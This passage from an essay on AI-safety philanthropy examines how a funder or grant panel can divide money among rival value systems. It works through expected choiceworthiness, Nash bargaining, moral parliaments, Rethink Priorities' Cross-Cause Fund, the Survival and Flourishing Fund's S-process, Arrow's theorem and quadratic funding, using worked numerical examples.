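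A longtermist may object that people not yet born should not depend on the generosity of today's voters. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, if citizens are willing to pay for them. Longtermists can try to persuade citizens to pay more. Many people who are not longtermists would also think it especially bad for their generation to be the last, so they may be willing to pay more than their own risk of death suggests.

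Each government also counts only the benefits to its own citizens, although a catastrophe caused by an American AI system could kill people everywhere. The world would then spend too little on protection, because each country would ignore the protection it gave to others. Private donors can help fill that gap. They can also pay for refuges that voters would not fund, since donors do not tax anyone to do it. But in politics, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to a policy based on cost-benefit analysis.

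### People who do not exist yet

Future people may have more at stake than anyone else, but they have no preferences now. A trustee who votes on their behalf has to guess what they will want, and may vote for what she wants herself. One trustee might be certain that future people would choose alignment research, while another is just as certain that they would choose protection against tyranny.

Another difficulty is that future people could far outnumber the living. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and the panel expects 80 billion more over the next several centuries. If everyone had one vote, the trustees for future people would outvote the living by ten to one on every question. Extending the period would reduce the living's share of the vote further. Few people would call that democracy, since the trustees would be unelected and nobody they represented could remove them.

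Counting future people's interests is easier to defend than giving them votes. Some of those interests are predictable. People alive in 2150 will almost certainly want clean water and not want to live under a dictator. The panel can give these interests weight even if some members see no duty to bring future people into existence.

### Animals and AI systems

The usual argument for counting animals is that pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not they can vote, reason or complain. A caged hen has an interest in getting out even though it has no opinion about grant policy. Some people answer that humans have special obligations to one another. This could justify giving a hen less weight than a person, just as parents give more weight to their own children, but giving the hen no weight at all would need a further argument.

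The first difficulty with AI systems is that nobody knows whether they feel anything. A chatbot that says it does not want to be switched off may do so because it learned from human writing, which makes its words weak evidence that it has an interest in staying on. A funder might reasonably pay for research into the question, as Good Ventures again allows, before giving any weight to the systems themselves.

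If AI systems could vote, a company could train a system to favour the company's preferred policy, then make a million copies to create a majority. Giving weight to the systems' interests instead of giving them votes would be less open to abuse, though the number of copies could still distort the calculation. The panel can avoid both problems for now by supporting AI-welfare research on the judgement of its human members.

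### How far the groups differ

It matters which of these groups the panel counts because even close allies can have different preferences. Coefficient Giving is one of GiveWell's largest funders and committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. Yet Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the funder places 25 percent more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does.

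Differences within the effective altruism movement are larger. Of the about 1,850 members who rated causes in a 2024 survey, roughly 70 percent called AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said so of global health and poverty. On average, they wanted 37 percent of the movement's resources to go to people in the near term, 35 percent to longtermist causes and 24 percent to animals in the near term.

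Less involved members of the movement wanted to give 46 percent to people in the near term and 30 percent to longtermist causes. More involved members wanted to give 30 percent to people in the near term and 39 percent to longtermist causes. Involvement may change people's priorities, or people with certain priorities may become more involved. Either way, a funder that consults its most active supporters will hear more support for longtermist causes than one that consults the whole movement.

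In experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential risk. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but did not noticeably reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present victims. It does not show how participants would divide a limited budget between immediate harms and existential risk.

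The panel could combine its sources as GiveWell did. Suppose it gives donors a 60 percent share, people exposed to harm from current AI systems 30 percent, and staff 10 percent. The table shows invented weights for each group and two ways of combining them.

| Source | Long-run survival | People alive now | Suffering in any being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| People exposed to current harms | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
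| Staff | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Donors 60%, exposed people 30%, staff 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Donors 30%, exposed people 60%, staff 10% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The first mixture produces the panel's original weights. If donors and exposed people swap shares, the greatest weight moves from long-run survival to people alive now, even though neither the evidence nor anyone's values have changed. Future people, animals and AI systems have no share in either mixture, so they count only as much as the donors, the staff and the exposed people care about them.

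## How can one funder divide money among rival value systems?

After choosing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for its value systems, the panel still has to turn those weights into grants. A single donor has the same task if she is unsure which value system is right. She can treat the weights as probabilities, so a weight of 0.5 on the long-run survival view means she thinks it is 50 percent likely to be correct. A donor who doubts that any value system is objectively right can instead treat the weights as a measure of how strongly each system appeals to her.

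The rules below start from the same weights and project scores but divide the panel's $6 million very differently. All the totals use the original scales.

| Rule | Grants | Long-run survival | People alive now | Suffering in any being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the value system with the most weight | $6M to alignment research | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| Weighted expected value | $6M to safety standards | 42 | 42 | 42 |
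| Weighted expected value, with the suffering scale multiplied by ten | $6M to AI-welfare research | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| Proportional shares | $3M to alignment research, $1.8M to audits, $1.2M to AI-welfare research | 34.2 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Nash bargaining with equal power | $6M to safety standards | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Nash bargaining with power set by the weights | $5.16M to safety standards, $0.84M to alignment research | 44.5 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

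The simplest rule is to follow the value system with the most weight, which requires no comparison between scales. But half of the total weight then has no influence, and the result depends on how the panel groups its views. Suppose the members who care about long-run survival split into a group that fears extinction and a group that fears permanent tyranny, with a weight of 0.25 each. The largest weight would then be the 0.3 for people alive now, and the whole budget would move from alignment research to audits, although nobody had changed their mind.

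### Weighted expected value

A funder can avoid that problem by multiplying each project's scores by the weights and adding up the results. For safety standards, the sum is:

(0.5 × 7) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 7) = 7.0

Standards narrowly score highest, ahead of alignment research at 6.8, audits at 3.7 and AI-welfare research at 3.0. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a value system favours an option. The rule handles uncertainty about values in the way people commonly handle uncertainty about facts.

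With factual questions, though, the possible outcomes usually share a unit, such as dollars or lives, while the panel's three scales have no common unit. Whoever drew up the suffering scale gave AI-welfare research 10 points per million dollars, but could equally have multiplied every score on that scale by ten. AI-welfare research would then win with 21, against 19.6 for standards. Standards stay ahead only if the multiplier is between 0.75 and about 7.7. Below that range, alignment research wins.

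Choosing the multiplier means deciding how much a point of reduced suffering is worth in points of survival. The weights are not enough to determine this, because they represent only how likely each value system is to be right. A funder who thinks the value systems are incommensurable will say that the question has no answer.

To put the same amount at stake under every value system, the panel could rescale the scores so that the worst project on each scale gets 0 and the best gets 1. Standards would still win, with a weighted score of 0.68 against 0.66 for alignment research.

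That result can depend on projects that nobody would fund. Suppose someone proposes a harmful project that every panel member rejects, which scores 1 for survival, 0 for people alive now and −10 for suffering. It widens the range of suffering scores, so the gap between standards and alignment research on that scale now counts for less. Alignment research rises to 0.75 and standards only to 0.71, so the panel would change its grant.

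### Proportional shares

The panel can avoid comparing the scales by dividing the money before choosing any projects. If each value system gets a share of the budget equal to its weight, $3 million goes to alignment research, $1.8 million to audits and $1.2 million to AI-welfare research. Multiplying the suffering scale by ten would not change this allocation, because AI-welfare research would still rank first on that scale.

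This rule is easy to explain, and it guarantees some money for every value system that has any weight. Its weakness is that nobody considers how a grant affects the other scales. Spending the whole $6 million on standards beats the proportional split by 7.8 points for survival, 12 for people alive now and 19.2 for suffering. A funder who is completely unsure which value system is right therefore has no reason to prefer the split.

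### Bargaining and the moral parliament

A funder can keep the protection of separate shares and still look for such improvements by imagining a negotiation. Each value system has a representative who tries to raise the score on one scale. If they fail to agree, each spends a proportional share, so the default scores are 34.2, 30 and 22.8. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the plan with the largest product of gains over the default:

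(survival − 34.2) × (people alive now − 30) × (suffering − 22.8)

If all the money goes to standards, the product is 7.8 × 12 × 19.2, or about 1,797. Moving $1 million from standards to alignment research lowers it to 10.8 × 9 × 15.2, or about 1,477. No mix of the four projects gives a higher product than standards alone.

Multiplying the suffering scale by ten would turn the gain of 19.2 into 192, but it would multiply every plan's product by ten, so the same plan would still win. The representatives therefore don't have to say how much a point on one scale is worth on another.

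The funder must also decide how much bargaining power each representative has. The calculation above gives them equal power and uses the weights only to set the default. If the weights also set bargaining power, the funder uses each representative's weight as an exponent on that representative's gain before multiplying the gains. The best plan then gives about $840,000 to alignment research and the rest to standards. Some funders may think this counts the weights twice.

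The default can matter even more. If the survival representative got to spend everything when negotiation failed, survival would score 60 by default. No plan could improve on that, so the others would have nothing to offer and alignment research would get all the money. Although the rule avoids a judgement about scales, the funder must still judge what each side could fairly expect without a deal.

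A moral parliament extends the idea of an imagined negotiation. The funder assigns each value system delegates in proportion to its weight, then asks what the delegates would decide after arguing, bargaining and voting. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord have developed a version of this approach, and Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied the bargaining.

In a parliament of 100, the panel's value systems would have 50, 30 and 20 delegates. Under majority rule, one more seat would let the survival delegates ignore everyone else. A lottery would prevent that: if the delegates could not agree, the funder would draw one at random to spend the whole budget. Alignment research would then have a 50 percent chance of getting the $6 million, audits 30 percent and AI-welfare research 20 percent. The expected scores are again 34.2, 30 and 22.8, so all the delegates would expect to do better by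 agreeing on standards.

Delegates can also trade votes on different decisions. Suppose the panel must decide whether to ban its grantees from running stressful experiments on AI systems that might be able to suffer. The 20 delegates focused on suffering might care more about the ban than about their share of the budget, while the others might care little about it. The 20 could give up some AI-welfare grants in return for the ban, and every delegate might be happier with the result. A funder who simply divided the money would miss this trade.

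The delegates are imaginary, so the funder has to guess what they would accept, and two funders with the same values could guess differently. A formula such as Nash's removes some of this guesswork. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users choose the delegates and compare several procedures. Its developers found that factual assumptions and the choice of procedure could each greatly change the result.

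### Coefficient Giving's four worldviews

Coefficient Giving has divided money among rival worldviews for years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, four of them now guide its work:

- Global health and wellbeing, which emphasises evidence and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk, which aims to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
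- Scientific and technological progress, which seeks improvements in research and innovation that build on one another.
- An animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern beyond humans.

Work on AI risk fits most naturally under the second worldview, but a donor could also support some of it to help people alive now.

Coefficient Giving first presents an argument against its own practice of dividing money among worldviews. An investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that one. Ordinary investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but a bad bet does not bankrupt a philanthropist in the same way, so she can take larger risks. If one worldview clearly offered the best opportunities, she should put all her money into it.

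Coefficient answers that its uncertainty is more fundamental than an investor's. An investor may not know which stock will rise, but she knows that she wants more money, whereas Coefficient's worldviews differ on what counts as a gain. Converting everything into a common unit, such as the value of saving a human life today, would already favour some worldviews over others. Coefficient concludes that the worldviews are often incommensurable and that there is plausibly no neutral way to choose between them.

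Coefficient admits that this position is controversial in philosophy and that, as a result, it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It generally allocates money according to how credible or well supported each worldview seems overall, though it says it has no precise formula. This resembles giving each worldview a proportional share, with the weights left to judgement.

The argument explains why Coefficient does not rank everything on one scale, but having as good a claim to be right as its rivals does not by itself entitle a worldview to part of the budget. Coefficient also makes an argument that works on a single scale. The best opportunities under any one worldview run out, so a large funder that stuck to one would be paying for weak projects while strong ones under other worldviews went unfunded.

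Suppose the panel in the example uses weighted expected value on the original scales, and each further million to a project does 10 percent less good than the one before. Standards get the first million, alignment research gets the second, and the two alternate until each has $3 million. Audits get nothing until the fourteenth million. Diminishing returns therefore support some diversification, especially for large funders, but they do not guarantee every worldview a share of a small budget.

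Coefficient also sees practical benefits in working across several causes. This makes it easier to move money when evidence or opinions change, lets staff apply lessons from one field to another, and attracts people with different outlooks. Coefficient thinks smaller donors, or those with stronger convictions, can reasonably concentrate on one area.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, made a different argument in 2016, based on a "veil of ignorance": which rule would people with different values accept before they knew which of them would control the money? Suppose one of three people, chosen at random, will receive $6 million. On each person's own scale, the first $2 million spent on their favourite cause does 10 points of good per million, and anything beyond that does 2 per million. A winner who spent all the money on that cause would score 20 + 8 = 28, so each person's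 expected score is about 9.3. If they agree in advance to divide the money equally, each is sure of 20.

All three would have good reason to accept that agreement. But a real donor already knows that she has the money, and she never made the promise, even if she would have. She might still think the exercise shows what is fair, or hope that donors with other values will treat her causes the same way. The result also depends on who takes part. If the imagined group included no one who cared about AI systems, the agreement would not set aside money for AI welfare.

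### The Cross-Cause Fund

Most funders who spread their money across worldviews set the shares by judgement, but Rethink Priorities has tried to calculate them. Its Cross-Cause Fund, announced on 20 May 2026, pools donations and distributes them among eight other funds (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Two work on global health, three on animal welfare and three on catastrophic risks. The last three are Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI and nuclear weapons and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

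Rethink Priorities first estimates what each fund achieves with an extra dollar, in units suited to its work, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided. At launch, it broke these estimates down by six time periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, and eight risk profiles, which range from taking the average result to giving extra weight to avoiding harm. It then scored the funds under 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, discounts for later effects and attitude to risk.

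Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* explains the scoring for each type of benefit:

score = moral weight × sum of (benefit in each period × discount factor for that period)

In one example, money given to GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the following ten and 65 in the eighty after that. With a moral weight of 1 for each year of life and discount factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 for the four periods, the years saved have a total value of about 12,900. Adding the value of less illness and higher incomes brings GiveWell's total to about 20,000.

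Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ under the same worldview, because preventing extinction could allow an enormous number of future people to live. It scores this high even though effects more than 500 years ahead count for only a tenth of their full value. Sentinel Bio would still be ahead if they counted for a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. Someone who gives those effects any noticeable weight and judges projects by their average result will therefore prioritize reducing catastrophic risks.

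A different attitude to risk can reverse the ranking. One risk profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile but much less to better ones. An outcome at the 98th percentile gets about 22 percent of its full weight, one at the 99th gets 1 percent, and one at the 99.9th gets none. Almost all the expected benefit from preventing extinction comes from these rare successes. Discounting them makes the estimated effect of each catastrophic-risk fund negative, because projects can also backfire, but hardly changes GiveWell's score.

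The same document shows how much the method of combining worldviews can matter. Suppose a donor has $10 million and is 80 percent confident in the sceptical attitude to risk and 20 percent confident in judging by the average. Proportional shares give $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Weighted expected value gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, since a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than GiveWell's score. With these figures, it does so whenever the donor is more than about 4.4 percent confident in judging by the average.

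Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism, because a view that the donor probably rejects controls the whole budget. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives it as a reason for preferring bargaining methods such as Nash's. Someone who thinks the stakes are that high could answer that, if future people count equally and the estimate of their number is right, ignoring so many people would be the greater mistake. The dispute then returns to how much to trust estimates that depend on rare successes.

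At launch, Rethink Priorities used nine methods for combining worldviews. It ran each method on an assumed budget of $200 million, allocating $2 million at a time and lowering a fund's score as that fund received more money. It then averaged the nine results, weighting each by its confidence in the method.

Averaging protects a funder from relying entirely on a bad method, but the averaged plan can be worse than a plan that went into it. Suppose the panel has equal confidence in proportional shares and equal-power Nash bargaining. The average plan puts $3 million into standards, $1.5 million into alignment research, $900,000 into audits and $600,000 into AI-welfare research. It scores 38.1, 36 and 32.4 on the three worldviews' scales, worse on each than spending everything on standards. A funder who averages should therefore check whether another plan does better for every worldview.

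### How AI changes the split

Advanced AI could make other work less useful, either by causing a catastrophe or by changing the world so much that today's projects no longer matter. To allow for this, Rethink Priorities cut the scores of all its non-AI funds by 40 percent at launch. In the comments on its announcement, Marcus Davis said he had chosen the figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation and suggested using a formal survey or expert panel in future.

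A commenter doubted that 46 percent of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI was advancing so quickly. Davis replied that even a 90 percent discount would not give AI much more, and that catastrophic risks as a whole would get less, because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. Attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the way the model combines worldviews also limit how much money moves, so the informal figure affected the split less than it might seem.

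Rethink Priorities has since revised the model. According to its *Methodology*, each fund now has its own AI multiplier, which is below 1 if AI makes the fund's work less effective and above 1 if AI makes it more effective. This improves on a single discount because AI might speed up one kind of research while making another pointless. The model now accounts separately for the risk that extinction cuts a fund's effects short.

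The revised model uses six methods for combining worldviews instead of nine. For each time period, it also separates the possibility that effects fade from the possibility that nobody can tell whether they are good or bad overall. Even in the launch version, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30 percent of the total weight, excluded all effects more than 100 years ahead.

Another revision splits the single moral weight that the launch version gave each species into the chance that an animal's welfare matters at all and how much it matters if it does. A 50 percent chance that a chicken suffers as much as a person has the same average value as certainty that it suffers half as much, but in the first case helping the chicken might achieve nothing. A donor who strongly wants to avoid that may treat the two cases differently.

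The recommended split still gives animal welfare a relatively large share. Rethink Priorities attributes this to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a lower risk of catastrophe. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, it acknowledges having less confidence in how the split divides money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear work, because that depends on very uncertain estimates of how much risk each area poses. Longview's AI fund received nothing in any of the worked examples. Under the worldview that judges by the average, it scored about a tenth as much as Sentinel Bio. Better estimates of AI risk could change that comparison even if the funder's values stayed the same.

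In May, Rethink Priorities promised to publish soon a detailed sensitivity analysis showing how far the split moves when the inputs change. In November, its methodology page still described a more advanced analysis as work in progress. Until such an analysis is published, donors cannot easily tell which judgements behind the recommendation matter most. They can test some of these judgements with Donor Compass, a free tool that runs a version of the model on a user's own answers.

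Another limitation is that the model represents moral theories by how highly they would score each fund. This suits theories on which the best action is the one with the best results. It is less suited to theories about rights and duties, on which an action can be wrong however much good it would do. Rethink Priorities describes its versions of such theories as proxies for their recommendations, not their reasoning.

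One reader of the announcement argued that the team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that none of its members seemed to have a special interest in global health, which could influence hundreds of small decisions. Davis answered that the project's leader had begun her career in global health, that staff from each area had reviewed the assumptions, and that critics could point to specific inputs they thought were wrong. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview and from the organisations behind all three of the animal welfare funds. Publishing the inputs helps people check them, but the researchers' judgement still affects the choice of worldviews and their weights.

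Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the first distribution came to just over $700,000, well under 1 percent of the $200 million budget assumed in designing the split. A split designed for that budget may spread a smaller sum too widely. In one of Rethink Priorities' own examples, a $10 million budget allocated under a single worldview went entirely to Sentinel Bio, while a $100 million budget was divided between biosecurity and nuclear work. The wider split makes more sense if the fund expects to grow quickly, or if it is advising many donors whose combined gifts are large.

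### Missed trades

Fixed budgets for each worldview can waste money even when every grant is the best one in its area. Nuño Sempere makes this objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose a funder gives $1 million a year each to alignment research and audits. In the first year there are excellent alignment proposals, so $1 million does 10 points of good in alignment research but only 4 in audits. In the second year the figures are reversed, so each area gets 14 points over the two years. If the funder had spent all of the first year's money on alignment research and all of the second year's on audits, each area would have got 20.

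Both totals rise, so the funder can see the improvement without knowing how alignment points compare with audit points. Believing that the two areas are incommensurable therefore doesn't answer the objection.

A funder can capture part of the gain by saving money within a bucket. If it held the audits budget for a year, that budget would score 20, but the alignment budget would still score 14 unless the funder could add borrowed money to it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy considered allowing saving within its buckets. It also saw some appeal in a principle of accepting, in exceptional cases, a modest loss under one worldview for an unusually large gain under another. Sempere found this inelegant and thought consistent exchange rates between areas would work better.

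A moral parliament offers another solution, because its delegates could agree to trade one year's money for the next year's. Sempere accepts that this might work but doubts it is the best approach. The exchange rate would depend on each side's negotiating skill or stubbornness, and a funder might satisfy her own preferences better by asking herself directly how much she values each outcome.

That advice is hardest to follow where the disagreement is greatest. Sempere considers methods for estimating value fairly advanced in global health, new in animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He would spend more on improving them, and guesses that this would cost a large foundation less than $10 million. Better estimates would reveal more trades. They could not give an exchange rate to a funder who thinks none exists, but that funder can still make the trades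 that improve every total.

### Badly drawn worldviews

Any method that divides money or power among worldviews also depends on how those worldviews are separated. Effective altruists have often sorted causes into three groups, prioritizing people alive now, people and animals alive now, or the long-term future. Critics argue that the first group is poorly justified because, if the goal is to reduce present suffering, there is no good reason to exclude animals. Including animals could move most of the money away from global health.

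They propose dividing the worldviews differently. One would aim to reduce suffering in any being, another would reliably improve people's health and abilities, and the last would back long shots with very high stakes. Global health would then have its own justification, because healthy people can support their families, work and solve problems that charities have not foreseen.

Many people who give to global health would reject that account of their reasons. They want to save a child because her life matters, whether or not she grows up to be productive. A funder who took the new worldview seriously might also have to favour education over saving infants, or working adults over retired people. Defenders of the proposal reply that a charity can value people's future contributions without trying to select the most productive people, since doing so could do more harm than good.

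Coefficient Giving now defines its worldviews partly by methods and standards of evidence, which meets some of this criticism but doesn't settle how many worldviews there should be. Under some rules, that number can greatly change the allocation. With equal-power Nash bargaining, the panel funds only standards. If it split the long-run survival view into two nearly identical versions, gave each its own representative and kept the same default, the best plan would move about $880,000 from standards to alignment research. A funder can prevent this by setting bargaining power according to weight, because dividing a weight of 0.5 into two halves leaves the total unchanged.

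The labels can also mislead. Jones's model supported large spending on extinction risk for the sake of people alive now, but a donor who hears "people alive now" may think of audits and biased hiring systems. If the panel accepted his assumptions, alignment research might deserve 9 points per million on that scale instead of 4. Its weighted expected value would then rise from 6.8 to 8.3, above the 7.0 for standards, without any change to anyone's values or to the weights.

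## How can a panel that disagrees about values recommend grants?

A single funder can choose her own weights, but a panel has to combine the judgements of people who may disagree about the facts as well as about what matters. It can give each member a share of the money to direct, hold a vote, or let small gifts from many people decide where a larger sum goes. These methods can favour different projects even when nobody's scores change.

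### How the S-process works

Jaan Tallinn makes many of his grants through the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators advised him. The process has five main steps:

1. The evaluators read the applications and write a marginal value function for each one, stating how much good each further dollar would do.
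2. They discuss their disagreements and revise their functions.
3. Tallinn writes similar functions for the evaluators, stating how much he values letting each of them direct a further dollar.
4. An algorithm gives each evaluator a simulated budget. The evaluators then take turns, and each turn pays for whatever that evaluator's function values most at that point.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

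The evaluators cannot discuss everything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in one 2023 round, evaluators chose topics by approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like.

Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Daniel, each have $300,000 to allocate in turns of $100,000. Real turns are much smaller ($1,000 in 2021). Ruth values the first $100,000 for alignment research at 10, the next at 8 and the third at 6. Daniel gives the same values to audits. Both value the first $100,000 for safety standards at 7 and the second at 5, and neither wants to fund the other's favourite.

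| Turn | Ruth pays for | Daniel pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment research (10) | Audits (10) |
| 2 | Alignment research (8) | Audits (8) |
| 3 | Safety standards (7) | Audits (6) |

On his last turn, Daniel would have funded standards if Ruth had not just done so. Her grant lowered the value of another $100,000 for standards to 5 on his function, so he funded audits instead.

The algorithm compares only scores from the same person, so nobody has to decide whether Ruth's 10 means as much as Daniel's 10. A project therefore needs just one evaluator who values it more than anything else they could fund. The fund intended this, and warns that the results do not represent the evaluators' average opinion.

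This protects unusual projects that a committee might reject, but it can leave good compromises unfunded. Suppose the panel has one evaluator for each value system, each with $2 million, and returns are constant. They would split the money evenly between alignment research, audits and AI-welfare research and give nothing to standards, even though spending everything on standards scored better than this split on all three scales.

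The fund partly corrects for this with a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's functions, giving each person equal influence. In the panel example, it would fund standards, which average 7, ahead of alignment research at 5.7 and the other two projects at 4 each. The simulated evaluator directed about a tenth of the money in 2025.

Opposition counts for much less than support. Evaluators can publicly disendorse a grant, but this does not stop it. In 2025, at least two evaluators disendorsed a grant to the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000.

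Suppose a project would do harm, and each of twelve evaluators has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it excellent. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them backs it is:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent

Discussion should lower that chance, because evaluators can warn each other. One evaluator in the 2021 round suggested going further and letting people enter negative values for harmful projects. But an evaluator could then use them to block a project she simply disliked, which would weaken the protection for unusual views.

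### Freedom, fairness and the 2025 results

Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has run two specialised tracks alongside its main one, one for freedom and one for fairness. Its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* defines a fair society as one where accidents such as birthplace do not decide people's prospects if that could be prevented, and a free society as one where people can pursue their aims without arbitrary interference from the powerful.

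The fund thinks everyone could benefit from both values. But at any given time, each value tends to have its strongest supporters on one side of politics, so a panel that looks for consensus may neglect them. Separate evaluators make it easier for applicants to reach people who already care about the relevant value.

In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million. About 86 percent went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, so the tracks mostly divided money between different kinds of AI work.

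| Track | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6M–$12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–$4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M–$4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Simulated average evaluator | none | no figure | $3.58M | not applicable |

The freedom evaluators directed nearly eight times as much money as the fairness evaluators. Tallinn may have trusted particular evaluators' judgement more, or the freedom evaluators may have found more projects they wanted to fund, so the difference does not show that he cares eight times as much about freedom.

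The tracks also overlapped heavily. Applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82 million from all the evaluators. The freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of their money went to applicants who had not flagged freedom. The fund says this overlap makes the distinctions between tracks less meaningful.

Three well-known organisations received very different patterns of support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could kill everyone and campaigns to stop its development. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy, and FAR AI mainly does technical safety research.

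| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

MIRI got 97 percent of its money from the freedom track. GovAI and FAR AI got most of theirs from the simulated average evaluator, which suggests that several people thought well of them but few put them first. These figures don't support the conclusion that people who value freedom prefer MIRI and people who value fairness prefer GovAI.

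One reason is that they show who paid, and an evaluator can approve of an organisation without paying for it. A main-track evaluator who liked MIRI may have left it to the freedom track, which was already funding it, just as Daniel left standards to Ruth. Two of the six main-track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead MIRI. In 2021, evaluators with a conflict of interest could not fund the organisation concerned. If the same rule applied in 2025, only four people on the main track could have funded MIRI.

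Factual judgements matter too. Two people who care equally about freedom may disagree about whether MIRI's campaign can succeed, or whether it would leave governments with too much power. With only three evaluators on a track, one person's forecast can change where more than a million dollars goes.

The form of the grant also affected the scores. Applicants could take some of their money as a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if they raise money elsewhere, and the algorithm gave them credit for the outside money. MIRI had to raise a dollar for every dollar of its $1,392,000 matching pledge. GovAI accepted 25 cents for each dollar it raised, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000.

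For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept both tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, to reach work that earlier rounds may not have supported. Each new round has its own evaluators and an expected $2 million to $4 million, so an animal charity in one of them no longer has to compete with alignment research for an evaluator's money. The fund expected to announce its main recommendations in September 2026 and the others by the end of November, but no results appear to be public yet.

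### Voting on the panel's projects

Suppose the panel votes instead, with one member for each value system and one vote each. Their scores give these rankings:

| Rank | Long-run survival | People alive now | Suffering in any being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment research | Audits | AI-welfare research |
| 2 | Safety standards | Safety standards | Safety standards |
| 3 | AI-welfare research | Alignment research | Alignment research |
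| 4 | Audits | AI-welfare research | Audits |

If the members vote only for their favourites, three projects tie and standards get no votes. But if they vote on two projects at a time, standards beat every rival by two to one. For example, the members who care most about people alive now and about suffering vote for standards over alignment research.

With approval voting, the result depends on the minimum score members require. If they approve every project that scores at least 5, standards get three votes and the others get one each. If they approve only projects that score at least 8, standards get none.

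Majority votes on pairs of projects do not always produce an overall winner. Suppose the panel stops considering standards, and two members change their minds about the projects they like least. The survival member now ranks audits above AI-welfare research, and the member for people alive now ranks AI-welfare research above alignment research. Alignment research would then beat audits, audits would beat AI-welfare research, and AI-welfare research would beat alignment research, each by two to one. If the panel held a knockout contest, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the winner.

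The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is very general. He considered rules that turn each member's ranking into a consistent ranking for the whole group, and asked whether one could meet four conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings the members might hold.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
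- No single member's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule can meet all four conditions. Voting on pairs fails to give a consistent ranking when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some other rules avoid this but break the condition about comparing two options.

Suppose the panel has ten members. To match the original weights, five prioritise long-run survival, three prioritise people alive now and two prioritise reducing suffering. Each member ranks the four options, giving 3 points to their favourite, then 2, 1 and 0. Alignment research and standards tie with 20 points each.

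If the panel adds the fifth project from earlier, which scored 5 on every scale, members award from 4 points down to 0. Nobody prefers the new project to standards, but the five members who rank alignment research below standards put it between the two. Standards now win by 30 points to 25, although nobody has changed their mind about standards or alignment research.

Many votes still give useful results despite Arrow's theorem. In the three-member panel, for example, standards beat every rival, and no paradox affects that result. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. The panel could add up its scores instead, but it would then need a way to convert between its scales. The S-process avoids the theorem differently, by dividing the money without producing a group ranking of the projects.

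### Quadratic funding and donation elections

A funder can also let a much larger group take part. In 2018 Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding, in which people give their own money to projects and a central fund adds more:

project's total = (sum of the square roots of its gifts)²

A project with many supporters gets far more than one that raises the same amount from a single donor. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 100, and squaring that sum gives a total of $10,000. The central fund adds nothing if one person gives the whole $100, because the square root is 10 and the total is still $100.

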